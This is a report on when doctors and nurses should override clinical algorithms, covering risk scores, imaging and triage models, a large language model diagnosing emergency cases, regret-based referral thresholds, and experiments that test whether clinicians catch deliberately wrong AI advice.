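This is compatible with the swap test. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, so a decision to admit tells us little about any one patient. Its likelihood ratio, calculated from the sensitivity and specificity in the first study, is only about 1.3. A decision to discharge is far more informative, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.04, but it applies to only 14% of patients, and the problem with recorded outcomes makes it look more informative than it is.

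A hospital might do better by using doctors' judgement for only some patients. For each of seven groups of patients, Alur and colleagues considered admitting everyone, discharging everyone or letting the doctor decide. This is a form of deferral, though the researchers choose among fixed groups instead of training a model to determine when to defer. The three options give 3⁷, or 2,187, possible policies across the seven groups, and the researchers highlighted two of them.

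| Policy | Decisions automated | Sensitivity | Needless admissions, as a share of patients who did not need hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone in the highest-risk group and let doctors decide the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Let doctors decide in one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The first policy has the same results as leaving every decision to the doctors, since they admitted everyone in the highest-risk group anyway. It might protect a very sick patient from a doctor's occasional lapse, but there was no such lapse in the test.

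The second policy saves many more beds. If 42% of patients need hospital care, it would avoid about 136 needless admissions per 1,000 patients but miss about ten more people who should have been admitted. It is better only if missing a patient does less than about 14 times the harm of a needless admission. Guidelines are stricter and call for an automated rule to catch at least 99% of the patients who need hospital care. Alur and colleagues accept that the policy may be unsuitable for real use.

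There are also reasons to doubt how good the second policy is. About 300 of the 724 test patients would have needed the hospital, so its sensitivity is based on roughly eight missed patients, compared with one for the doctors. The researchers picked it after seeing how all 2,187 policies performed on those same patients, which tends to make the standout policies look better than they are. A crude rule that needs no doctor, admitting everyone who scores above 2, did nearly as well across the full dataset. It had 97% sensitivity and needlessly admitted 57% of the patients who could have gone home.

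In most hospitals, by contrast, the doctor decides when to follow the algorithm. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, point out that this changes which algorithm is best. Suppose one doctor ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, believing that it underrates their danger, and another ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. The first doctor needs a score that is accurate for people without high blood pressure, and the second needs one that is accurate for younger people. These may be different scores, even if one is more accurate overall. The researchers prove that a single score can be close to the best available for both doctors if each follows simple rules about when to ignore it and the developers build the score with those rules in mind. Developers would find it much harder to allow for a doctor who ignores the score unpredictably.

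### Giving the software more to read

A doctor who can talk to the patient can easily know more than a score with nine inputs, but modern software can read scans and the full text of a medical record. In the simulated example, giving the algorithm U would cut its error from 1.33 to 1.00, which is the part due to chance. The doctor would then have nothing left to add, though the doctor might still be the only person who could find out U and record it.

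#### Images

Alur, Raghavan and Shah also studied a task in which the doctor had no extra information. Three radiologists and eight algorithms looked for atelectasis, a partly or completely collapsed lung, on 500 chest X-rays. The algorithms came from the leaderboard of a public competition and had all been trained on the same 224,316 images. On average, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well.

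On 148 of the X-rays, or 29.6%, all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung. In the study, the radiologists did better than every algorithm on this group, but by a correlation measure that gives zero to anyone who answers yes every time, as every algorithm did here. The published percentages correspond to 106 X-rays with the condition and 42 without, so one can check what happened when a radiologist contradicted all eight.

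| | Correctly cleared, out of 42 | Wrongly cleared, out of 106 | Share of reversals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 41% |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 53% |

The radiologists were right only about half the time when they reversed the algorithms. Their reversals were still informative, because between 47% and 59% of the patients whom a radiologist cleared had a collapsed lung, compared with 72% of the whole group. But a risk of around 50% would justify ignoring the algorithms only if the threshold for acting were above that level. A second look from another reader would make more sense than an override.

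The agreement of eight algorithms is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since models trained on the same images may make the same mistakes. The comparison may favour the radiologists, because a majority vote of five other radiologists determined which answers counted as correct. These algorithms are older, so the 29.6% is a poor guide to how often a radiologist could improve on a current one.

#### Triage notes

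In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested nurses who had the patient in front of them. At six New York emergency departments in September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted. A model trained on earlier visits from a dataset of 1.8 million made the same prediction using the patient's history, vital signs and triage notes.

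Across 46,912 visits, the nurses correctly predicted whether the patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time, and they identified 64.8% of the patients who were. At one setting, the model was correct 85.4% of the time and identified 70.8% of admitted patients. At a stricter setting, the model was correct 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.2% when the nurse's prediction was counted as a vote alongside it. Nover and colleagues conclude that the nurses added nothing to the model.

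That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A vote gives a nurse's opinion the same weight for every patient, whereas the doctor's forecast in the simulation was useful only when a formula weighted it correctly. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because only about 20% of the patients were admitted, so predicting that everyone would go home would have been right about 80% of the time. The nurses could answer only yes or no, and the study did not record how confident they were. Nover and colleagues cite earlier work by Cameron's team in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better than it when they were confident.

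Much of the nurses' judgement was already in the model's inputs, which included the triage notes and urgency rating. The rating was one of the strongest single predictors, so the model, like CONCERN, was partly using what nurses had noticed. Predictions were also judged by whether a doctor admitted the patient, not whether the patient needed admission, so a nurse who correctly sensed danger in someone the doctor sent home would be counted as wrong.

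#### The full emergency record

Large language models can use more of the record. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced internal medicine doctors the same text from the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, all of whom were later admitted. At three stages of each patient's care, the model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses, and two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

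| Information available | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse's record | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's notes and test results | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Notes on admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

*Science* published a later version, with 76 cases, in April 2026. At triage the model scored 67.1% and the doctors 50.0% and 55.3%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Since o1 dates from December 2024, current models would probably do better with the same records.

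Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model picked out a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, from the patient's record and correctly suggested it as the explanation. A doctor who overrode that suggestion because it didn't match what they saw at the bedside would have relied on less information than the model, at least on this point.

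The experiment cannot show whether the doctor at the bedside still has an advantage, because the two doctors who competed with o1 never met the patients. The later notes also contained the treating doctors' examination findings and reasoning. A model that reads "abdomen rigid" in a note is using an observation that someone made by touching the patient. At triage, o1 led the better of the two doctors by about 11 percentage points. On admission it led by about 4, a difference of only three patients. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions are often about where a patient should go and what to do immediately, and a list of diagnoses doesn't settle either.

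More text may not always help the model. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told the US broadcaster NPR that the model would probably have done worse with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

#### Recorded conversations

A recording of the consultation could give software some of what the notes leave out. If a bleeding patient tells the doctor about a blood thinner, the software would receive that information even if nobody typed it, and it might also detect a weak or breathless voice. But a recording contains answers only to the questions someone asked. It would not show that the patient looked grey unless the doctor noticed and said so.

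The swap test could measure how much of the doctors' advantage remains after each of these additions. Alur and colleagues point out that researchers can pair patients by a model's prediction instead of by its inputs. A hospital could therefore pair patients who were assigned the same risk by a model using the whole record, and check whether the bedside doctors' decisions still separated those who came to harm from those who did not. It would also need to follow up the patients sent home closely enough to detect problems that would have been found if they had been admitted. When Alur and colleagues matched 1,000 pairs of patients by the Glasgow-Blatchford Score alone, 36 swaps increased the error and 3 reduced it. If a model with access to the notes, scans and conversation has captured what the doctors knew, pairing patients by its predictions should bring those two numbers closer together.

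## Cancer tests and referrals: how anticipated regret changes the decision

A doctor could still reject a model's recommendation even if the model captured everything the doctor knew about the patient. Suppose software estimates that a man with a change in bowel habit has a 2% chance of cancer and recommends against an urgent referral. His GP accepts the estimate but refers him urgently anyway, because the GP would regret missing a cancer far more than sending a healthy man for tests.

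Alvan Feinstein, an American physician and epidemiologist, called this influence the "chagrin factor" in a 1985 article. He thought doctors often imagine each possible mistake and choose the option that would leave them with the least chagrin, instead of calculating which option does the most good on average.

Economists had already put a similar idea into mathematics. In 1982 David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed what became known as regret theory, in which people care about what they get and also about what the other choice would have brought them. Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, write a person's satisfaction with a choice as

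U(outcome) + k × g(U(outcome) − U(outcome of the other choice))

U is the value of an outcome in itself. The function g converts the difference between the two outcomes into a feeling, which is regret if the other choice would have been better and rejoicing if it would have been worse. k is the weight the person gives to that feeling. If k is zero, only the outcome matters, as in ordinary decision analysis. A patient who declines an operation and then gets worse loses some health and, if k is above zero, also suffers from knowing that the operation would have helped.

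### A threshold made of two regrets

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues began applying regret to medical decisions in 1999. In their approach, a doctor can feel regret of omission after failing to give needed care, or regret of commission after giving unneeded care. Call the first O and the second C, and let p be the probability of disease. A doctor who does nothing expects regret of p × O, and a doctor who acts expects (1 − p) × C. The two are equal at the regret threshold, which is the ordinary action threshold with regret in place of benefit and harm:

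Pt = C / (C + O) = 1 / (1 + O/C)

*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) proposed measuring the two regrets by asking the doctor. The doctor rates how much they would regret failing to give necessary treatment, and how much they would regret giving unnecessary treatment, from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret they could feel). A doctor who answers 60 and 30 regards the first mistake as twice as bad as the second, so the treatment threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%.

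In one illustration of the method, two imaginary doctors agree that a man has a 20% chance of prostate cancer but differ in how much they would regret each mistake. The first rates the regret of missing a cancer at 50 and of doing a needless biopsy at 10, so this doctor would offer a biopsy when the chance of cancer is above about 17%. The second rates them at 70 and 60, which raises the threshold to 46%, and would not offer this man a biopsy.

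The rating scale has a weakness when one mistake is many times worse than the other. A doctor who rates a missed cancer at the maximum of 100 would have to rate a needless referral at about 3 to get a threshold of 3%. A rating of 10, still very low on the scale, would triple the threshold to 9%. Probably few people can rate their feelings that precisely near the bottom of a scale.

### When regret changes nothing

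Adding regret to a calculation does not necessarily change the answer. Tsalatsanis and colleagues defined regret as the difference between the value of the outcome the patient had and the value of the outcome the right choice would have brought. They proved that, under this definition, minimising expected regret leads to exactly the same formulas as maximising net benefit, the standard measure of whether a prediction model is worth using. Net benefit is the good done for patients with the disease minus the harm done to those without it.

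The 1,000 invented thyroid nodules from the start of the report, 50 of them cancerous, show why. If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, each missed cancer counts as 19 and each needless biopsy as 1 in the totals below.

| Policy | Missed cancers | Needless biopsies | Total regret | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0 |
| Biopsy everybody | 0 | 950 | 950 | 0 |
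| Biopsy flagged nodules | 5 | 190 | 285 | 665 |

Regret and net benefit add up to 950 in every row, so the policy with the least regret always has the greatest net benefit. Regret in this sense is the same as the patient's loss. The regret a doctor feels changes the decision only if it is out of proportion to what the patient stands to gain or lose.

Fujii and Osaki show how anticipated regret can change the decision to seek treatment. In their example, a person with a cough and fever has a 25% chance of a serious illness such as pneumonia. Treatment is worth 0.45 units to someone who has the illness and leaves someone who has only a cold 0.2 units worse off. The ordinary threshold is therefore 0.2/0.65, or 31%, and this person should stay at home. If regret grows in proportion to the loss, it raises both amounts by the same proportion, and the threshold stays at 31% whatever the value of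 k. If regret instead grows with the cube of the loss, a loss twice as large feels eight times as bad. With k set at 3, the threshold then falls to 20%, and the same person should seek treatment.

Bell had argued for this kind of curve because it could explain behaviour that ordinary theory could not, such as buying both insurance and lottery tickets. The curve gives disproportionate weight to the worse mistake. For most cancer referrals, that is missing a cancer, so disproportionate regret should make doctors refer more. If a treatment can harm a healthy patient more than it can help a sick one, the same curve raises the threshold for treating and should make doctors treat less often.

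### Mistakes a doctor can live with

Doctors also tolerate some mistakes. Tsalatsanis and colleagues define acceptable regret as the share of a treatment's benefit that a decision-maker is willing to give up, or the share of its harm they are willing to cause, if the decision proves wrong.

One proposed method is to ask the doctor about 100 men like the patient in the room. If each has a 20% chance of cancer, 20 of them need a biopsy. Suppose one doctor would tolerate failing to biopsy one of those 20, or 5%. In the model, that doctor could withhold a biopsy without undue regret from any patient whose risk is below 5%. Suppose a second doctor would tolerate needless biopsies for 40 of the 80 men without cancer, or 50%. That doctor could accept doing a biopsy on anyone whose risk is above 50%.

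Acceptable regret can lead a doctor to ignore a model that works. In the prostate example, a doctor with a threshold of 20% would do best by following the model, but its advantage over doing no biopsies is less than 0.01 on the net-benefit scale. If the doctor considers a loss of 0.01 acceptable, the two policies count as equivalent, and Tsalatsanis and colleagues conclude that the doctor can disregard the model. However, a difference of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one more cancer per 100 men with no extra needless biopsies. In a clinic that sees 1,000 such men, a loss that the doctor finds tolerable for one patient could mean up to ten missed cancers.

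### A referral at 2% risk

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets a 3% risk threshold for urgent cancer referrals. At that level of risk, doctors refer about 33 people for each cancer found. If referring and not referring are equally good at 3%, the threshold formula implies that missing a cancer is 97/3, or about 32, times as bad as a needless referral.

A GP who thinks a missed cancer is 60 times as bad as a needless referral has a threshold of 1/61, or 1.6%, and would refer patients with a 2% risk whom the 3% rule leaves out. Among 1,000 such patients, 20 have cancer, so referring them all means 980 needless referrals. If each needless referral counts as one unit of harm, the GP's weighting favours referral because missing the 20 cancers would count as 1,200 units. The 3% rule implies a weighting of about 32, which puts the harm of missing them at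 about 650 units and favours not referring.

| | Missed cancer counts 32 times | Missed cancer counts 60 times |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of referring 20 patients with cancer | 640 | 1,200 |
| Harm of referring 980 without it | 980 | 980 |
| Net result | −340 | +220 |

The GP has overridden the recommendation because of values, not facts. A second GP might refer the same man because he mentioned blood in his stools, which nobody had recorded and which raised the second GP's estimate of his cancer risk to 5%. The two overrides look identical in the referral records, and following up the patients would test only the second GP's reason. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask each GP how likely they thought cancer was.

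Values can also make a doctor refer fewer patients than the guideline recommends. A GP who counts a missed cancer as only ten times as bad as a needless referral has a threshold of 9%, so would not refer a patient with a 5% risk.

### Regret and PSA tests

In *Avoidance of Anticipated Regret*, Sorum, Mullet and colleagues (2004) studied whether doctors who expect more regret make different decisions about the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, a blood test that can point to prostate cancer. They asked 32 American and 33 French primary care physicians how likely they would be to order the test for each of 32 imaginary men who had come for a routine check-up. The doctors then rated how much regret they would feel about each of 12 other imaginary men, who now had advanced prostate cancer and for whom they had supposedly decided against the test several years earlier.

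Doctors who expected more regret were more likely to order the test. Among the French doctors the correlation was 0.64, so differences in expected regret could account for about 40% of the variation in their willingness to test. The correlation cannot show that regret caused the testing, because a doctor who believes strongly in PSA tests would order more of them and also feel worse about having skipped one.

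Doctors expected more regret if the man was 55 than if he was 75, and if an earlier examination had found an irregular prostate. Both factors matter medically, because a younger man with advanced cancer usually loses more years of life, and an irregular prostate is a warning the doctor should have heeded. Doctors also expected more regret if the man had asked for the test and they had refused, although his request does little to change his chance of cancer or the harm it does him. This extra regret may reflect respect for what he wanted, or fear of blame. The patient's request affected American doctors more than French ones, and American doctors expected more regret overall.

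The study asked only about regret of omission. A PSA test can lead to a biopsy and treatment for a cancer that would never have caused trouble, and a doctor might regret having ordered the test. Without a rating for that regret, nobody can calculate the doctors' thresholds.

### Doctors who held back

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, measured both kinds of regret. They surveyed 39 practising physicians and two other people about six imaginary patients who might have a blood clot in the lungs or a relapse of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They varied the treatment's benefit relative to its harm. They also gave participants published figures on benefits and harms, and told them how probable the disease must be for treatment to be worthwhile. In the three cases of a possible lung clot, the probability of disease was always 50%.

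| Benefit of treatment relative to harm | Doctors who would treat | Median ratio of omission regret to commission regret | Threshold from that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 5.26 | 16% |
| Intermediate | 98% | 3.18 | 24% |
| Low | 39% | 0.98 | 50.5% |

The last column gives the threshold, calculated by applying the regret formula to the median ratio. In the first two cases the threshold is well below the 50% chance of a clot, and nearly everyone would treat. In the third it is just above 50%, and most would not treat.

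The published figures favoured treatment in all three cases, but most of the doctors decided against it in the third because they anticipated regret about possibly harming a patient who had no clot. Anticipated regret here led doctors to treat fewer patients than the calculation favoured, although it is often blamed for too many tests and treatments.

Across all six cases, the ordinary threshold correctly predicted 68% of the decisions and the regret threshold 76%, a difference that could just about be due to chance. A third model did best, at 85%. It starts from the ordinary threshold and moves it up or down according to the doctor's regrets, with a weight for how strongly intuition influences the decision. (The published odds ratios for the third model, 1.75 against the ordinary threshold and 2.61 against the regret threshold, appear to be the wrong way round.)

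The survey was small. Doctors rated their regrets and made their decisions in the same questionnaire, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their decisions. The third model can also fit the answers in more ways than the simple thresholds can, so it needs testing on other doctors.

The researchers later extended this third model to diagnostic tests in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015). They found that if a doctor relies entirely on intuition, the probability of disease no longer affects the decision. The doctor compares how bad the two mistakes would feel, as if each were equally likely, and acts to avoid the worse one. A test or an algorithm that estimates risk would be useless to this doctor because neither could change the decision.

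### GPs given a cancer-risk algorithm

*Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much doctors' values still matter once they have seen an algorithm's estimate. In the study, 200 GPs in England assessed nine imaginary patients with possible bowel cancer. Three patients had a risk of 1% to 2%, three had 5% to 9% and three had 21% to 40%. For each patient, the GPs rated how likely they were to make an urgent referral, on a five-point scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and judged the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. They then saw the algorithm's estimate and could change both answers.

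The GPs changed their judgement of risk 35% of the time but their referral answer only 25% of the time. When they changed the referral answer, they moved away from referring in 268 cases and towards it in 176. If "uncertain" is counted as a wrong answer, the share of answers that agreed with the 3% threshold rose from 68.7% to 74.7%. About one in seven definite answers still went against the threshold after the GP had seen the estimate.

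Afterwards the GPs rated the benefits and harms of referral in general to patients, to the health service or society, and to themselves or their practice. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how bad it was to miss a cancer and how bad it was to refer someone needlessly. The median gap between those two ratings was 65 points.

GPs who saw more benefit to patients were more likely to refer, and none of their other values was as strongly linked to referral. Benefits and harms to the health service mattered less, and those to the GP or the practice had no detectable effect. GPs with a larger gap between their two error ratings also referred more, but the effect was small. A GP whose gap was 50 points wider would score about 0.2 points higher on the five-point referral scale. Moving up one category of judged risk, say from low to medium, went with a rise of 0.8 points. So the GPs' values influenced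 their referrals, but judged risk influenced them much more. Seeing the algorithm's estimate did not significantly weaken the effect of values.

Kostopoulou and colleagues also asked the GPs how many people without cancer it would be acceptable to refer in order to find one cancer. The median answer was 33, close to what the NICE threshold implies. But 17% of the GPs said 90 or more, which corresponds to a threshold of about 1%. The GP in the earlier example, who weighs a missed cancer 60 times as heavily as a needless referral, is therefore within the range of views these GPs held. The GPs' answers did not predict their referrals. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that people decide using rough ideas such as "better safe than sorry" and find it hard to turn these into exact numbers. If so, a threshold calculated from a doctor's stated numbers may not predict well what that doctor will do.

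The study measured how serious GPs thought each mistake was, but did not measure regret. GPs answered the values questions last, so they may have given answers consistent with the referrals they had just made. Because the patients were imaginary, no GP faced a complaint, a full clinic or a hospital asking for fewer referrals. The GPs showed no apparent self-interest in the study, but they might under those pressures.

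Other evidence also suggests that the inclination to refer depends partly on the doctor. In earlier research described by Kostopoulou and colleagues, 165 British GPs took part in two studies about a year apart, judging imaginary patients with possible bowel cancer in one and possible cancer of the upper digestive tract in the other. GPs who were quick to refer in one study were also quick to refer in the other, though those who were good at picking out likely cancers in one were not especially good at it in the other.

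### How a recommendation adds to regret

The GPs saw a percentage with no advice attached. Doctors may regret missing a cancer more if they rejected a tool's recommendation to refer the patient than if they received no recommendation.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this effect mathematically by assuming that a mistake is worse for a decision-maker if it went against the recommendation. It might be worse because of an audit or the fear of a lawsuit. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, might also make it worse if the doctor treats the recommended action as the baseline for counting losses.

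In the referral example, if a missed cancer is 32 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is a 1 in 33 chance of cancer, or about 3%. Suppose that either mistake feels twice as bad if the doctor made it against the tool's advice.

| Recommendation | Felt cost of a missed cancer | Felt cost of a needless referral | Doctor's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 1 | 3.0% |
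| Refer | 64 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Do not refer | 32 | 2 | 5.9% |

Suppose the tool gives a woman a 4% risk and recommends referral. She tells the GP about a recent clear colonoscopy at another hospital, which was missing from the tool's data, and the GP lowers the estimate to 2%. The GP would not normally refer her at that risk, but the tool's recommendation has lowered the threshold to 1.5%, so the GP refers her despite the colonoscopy result. In the opposite case, the tool recommends against referral and the GP learns something that raises the estimate to 5%. That is above the usual threshold, but the recommendation has raised the threshold to 5.9%, so the GP does not refer.

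McLaughlin and Spiess expect the second effect to be weaker in practice, because doctors who order an unnecessary test rarely face much criticism. If that effect is weaker, regret makes it harder for doctors to override a recommendation to act than a recommendation to wait.

They prove that advice can be worse than no advice if a doctor strongly fears contradicting the algorithm and has much better information than it does. One remedy they propose is for the tool to withhold its recommendation, or even its risk score, in borderline cases. The doctor then loses some information but is free to use what the algorithm lacks. They also note that if a doctor's values were already badly out of line with the patient's, reluctance to contradict good advice might bring decisions closer to what the patient needs.

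All this depends on the assumption that people regret a mistake more when they have rejected advice. Stachowicz and Idzikowska ran a relevant experiment outside medicine in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*. Their 212 participants imagined buying airline tickets, a winter jacket or shares with advice from an AI system or a human expert. The purchase always turned out badly. Half the participants read that they had followed wrong advice, and half that they had rejected correct advice.

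Overall, people reported about as much regret after following bad advice as after rejecting good advice. Rejecting good advice produced more regret when the decision was about shares, but following bad advice produced more when it was about a jacket. Regret also did not differ overall between advice from an AI and advice from a human expert. It was slightly higher after following bad advice from the AI than from the expert, and slightly higher after rejecting good advice from the expert than from the AI, but neither difference was statistically significant by itself.

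The experiment does not support the assumption in general, but it is only weak evidence against it. Answers to the questions on the regret scale were not very consistent with one another, so the scale may have missed real differences. Overpaying for a jacket is also very different from missing another person's cancer, for which a doctor may have to answer to the patient, a colleague or a court.

### The case for and against acting on regret

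Some researchers think regret deserves a place in medical decisions. Most treatments have several benefits and harms that are hard to weigh against each other, such as a longer life and incontinence. Tsalatsanis and colleagues argue that imagining the regret one might feel combines these into a single judgement that draws on both intuition and analysis. *How Should We Understand Regret as a Moral Psychological Experience* (Spaulding and Fischkoff, 2025) also describes constructive regret, which leads surgeons to reflect on a bad outcome, refine their judgement and communicate better with patients.

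The findings of Kostopoulou and colleagues offer some support for this view. If GPs who refer at low risks do so mainly because they see a benefit to patients, their overrides may express a moral position different from the one behind the 3% threshold. The choice of threshold also reflects the values of the people who set it, so an algorithm that applies it is no more neutral than a doctor who applies another.

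But regret can also carry over from one patient to the next. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes research by Hemmerich and colleagues on doctors monitoring small aneurysms, bulges in the body's main artery that can burst. Guidelines advise waiting while the bulge is small. Doctors who had a patient die during the wait operated sooner on later patients, even when this contradicted the guidelines. The death was a reason to check whether the guidelines were sound, but it was very little evidence about the next patient's risk, and operating early would expose that patient to the dangers of surgery sooner.

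Spaulding and Fischkoff warn that regret over one patient can bias a surgeon's decision about another. A surgeon who regrets an operation that went badly may withhold surgery from a later patient who needs it, while one who regrets not having operated may insist on surgery for a similar patient even if the evidence is against it.

Doctors also differ in how much regret they feel. *Regret and Therapeutic Decisions in Multiple Sclerosis Care* summarises a survey of 221 physicians in which those more inclined to analytical thinking reported less regret, and those who always look for the best possible option reported more. A patient's chance of a referral should not depend on which of these doctors is on duty.

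Doctors' regret may also be lopsided because they see the results of some mistakes more than others. A GP who misses a cancer is likely to find out, because the patient comes back ill or a hospital writes. A GP who refers someone needlessly may hear only that the tests were clear, and sees little of the weeks of worry or the discomfort of a colonoscopy. GPs may therefore learn to dread missing a cancer much more than making a needless referral, even if patients would weigh the two mistakes differently. *Regret among primary care physicians* points out that researchers have rarely studied the regret doctors feel after making a diagnosis, so there is little direct evidence on whether this happens.

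### Asking patients what they would regret

The patient's regret should count for more than the doctor's, because the patient lives with the consequences of either a missed cancer or an unnecessary test. If a man at 2% risk would never forgive himself for turning down a colonoscopy, a doctor who refers him for that reason is acting on the man's values. But the referral mainly protects the doctor if the man would rather avoid the test and the doctor presses him to have it because she could not bear to miss a cancer.

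A GP could find out by asking the patient the two rating questions. Tsalatsanis and colleagues wrote them for physicians, but they note that patients and relatives can also feel regret, and they planned to extend the method to decisions that doctors and patients share. A ratio of 32 to 1 is hard to express on a scale from 0 to 100, so a question about people may work better. The GP could say that about 2 in 100 people with these symptoms have cancer, then ask whether the patient would more regret having tests that found no cancer or being one of the two and having waited. The answer would still depend on how the GP described the tests.

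Another approach is to tell patients how often other people regretted each choice. *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making* (2016) tested this with 184 healthy women, who imagined having early breast cancer and chose between removing the lump and removing the whole breast. All of them read a leaflet on the two operations, and for a randomly chosen half it included rates of regret from earlier studies. In one of those studies, 24.1% of women regretted having the breast removed. Among women who saw the regret rates, 91% chose to remove only the lump, compared with 77% of those who read the standard leaflet.

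The figures clearly influenced the choice, but they may not have improved it. The participants were 22 years old on average and did not have cancer, and nobody could check whether they would have been happier with their decision. Other women's regret is also an uncertain guide to one's own. Patients who choose to have the whole breast removed may differ from those who do not, and some who regretted it might also have regretted the smaller operation.

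Clinics can also measure regret after a decision. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of fertility decisions in women with cancer, describes a five-item scale with statements such as "I regret the choice that was made". The review adds that regret may change over time, so an answer given a month after surgery may not hold years later.

The kind of regret also matters. Connolly and Reb, in *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions*, distinguish regret about the choice, its outcome and how the person reached it. A patient whose cancer turns up a year after a decision not to refer may wish things had gone differently and still think the decision was reasonable. Another may be angry mainly because the GP never mentioned that a referral was possible. Lowering the referral threshold from 3% to 1.6% would not address the second patient's complaint if the GP still decided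 without asking.

GPs cannot decide every referral on anticipated regret alone, even the patient's own. Urgent clinics have a limited number of appointments, and a person with a 2% risk of cancer who takes one may delay the diagnosis of someone with a 10% risk. Neither the patient nor the GP is likely to feel much regret about that stranger. The people who set a threshold for the whole health service can take the stranger into account, which gives a GP some reason to follow the threshold even when both the GP and the patient would prefer a referral.

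## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

Hospital records are a poor guide to how often clinicians catch an algorithm's mistakes, because nobody may ever learn whether the algorithm was wrong. Some researchers therefore write the bad advice themselves and count how many clinicians reject it. They also have to count how often clinicians reject good advice, since a clinician who rejected everything would catch every error.

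### Extreme doses in a simulated intensive care ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each treated six patients with sepsis. The doctor examined the patient, read the chart and the monitor, and chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation. The doctor chose the doses again and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

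The researchers wrote every recommendation themselves instead of using a real AI. Each doctor received six, two of which were unsafe because the dose of one or both drugs was far too high or far too low. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase noradrenaline for a patient with leaking, infected heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

Over 228 trials, the doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes requests for senior help, assuming the senior doctor would have rejected the advice. But doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they had seen any recommendation. The 29% doesn't include requests for help, so it should be compared with the 83% rather than the 92%.

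Those percentages correspond to 63 of 76 unsafe recommendations and 44 of 152 safe ones, so 59% of the doctors' 107 stops were justified. That share depends heavily on how often the advice is unsafe, which here was one time in three. If it were one time in 100 and doctors behaved the same way, then of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones, making about 97% of their stops needless. Needless stops might do little harm, because nobody knows the ideal doses in sepsis and the doctor's own choice could be just as good. The doctors' initial doses for the same patient varied widely.

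Junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than senior doctors (79% against 83%, a difference that could be due to chance), but they asked for a second opinion far more often. In one of each doctor's unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe doses to accepting them.

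The doctors also wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of the 38. They looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe. They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin, so there was no sign that they rechecked the patient's data to work out what was wrong.

They may not have needed to, because each doctor had just assessed the patient and chosen a dose, and an extreme recommendation would stand out against it. This check works only if the first assessment was sound. A doctor who had overlooked something in the chart could reject good advice because it differed from their own mistaken dose, and never find the oversight. Festor and colleagues also note that an AI designed to improve on current practice will sometimes recommend doses that look odd but are better, so doctors need some way to tell these from dangerous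 ones.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the same 19 doctors and found no clear increase in attention to the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe, although the sample was too small to rule one out. The doctors gave the explanations an average rating of 3.2 out of 4, but they did not look most at the ones they rated most useful.

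### Plausible diagnoses from a chatbot

Doctors did worse when the errors planted in AI advice were believable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports Qazi and colleagues' trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. A summary in NEJM Clinician described these errors as clinically significant.

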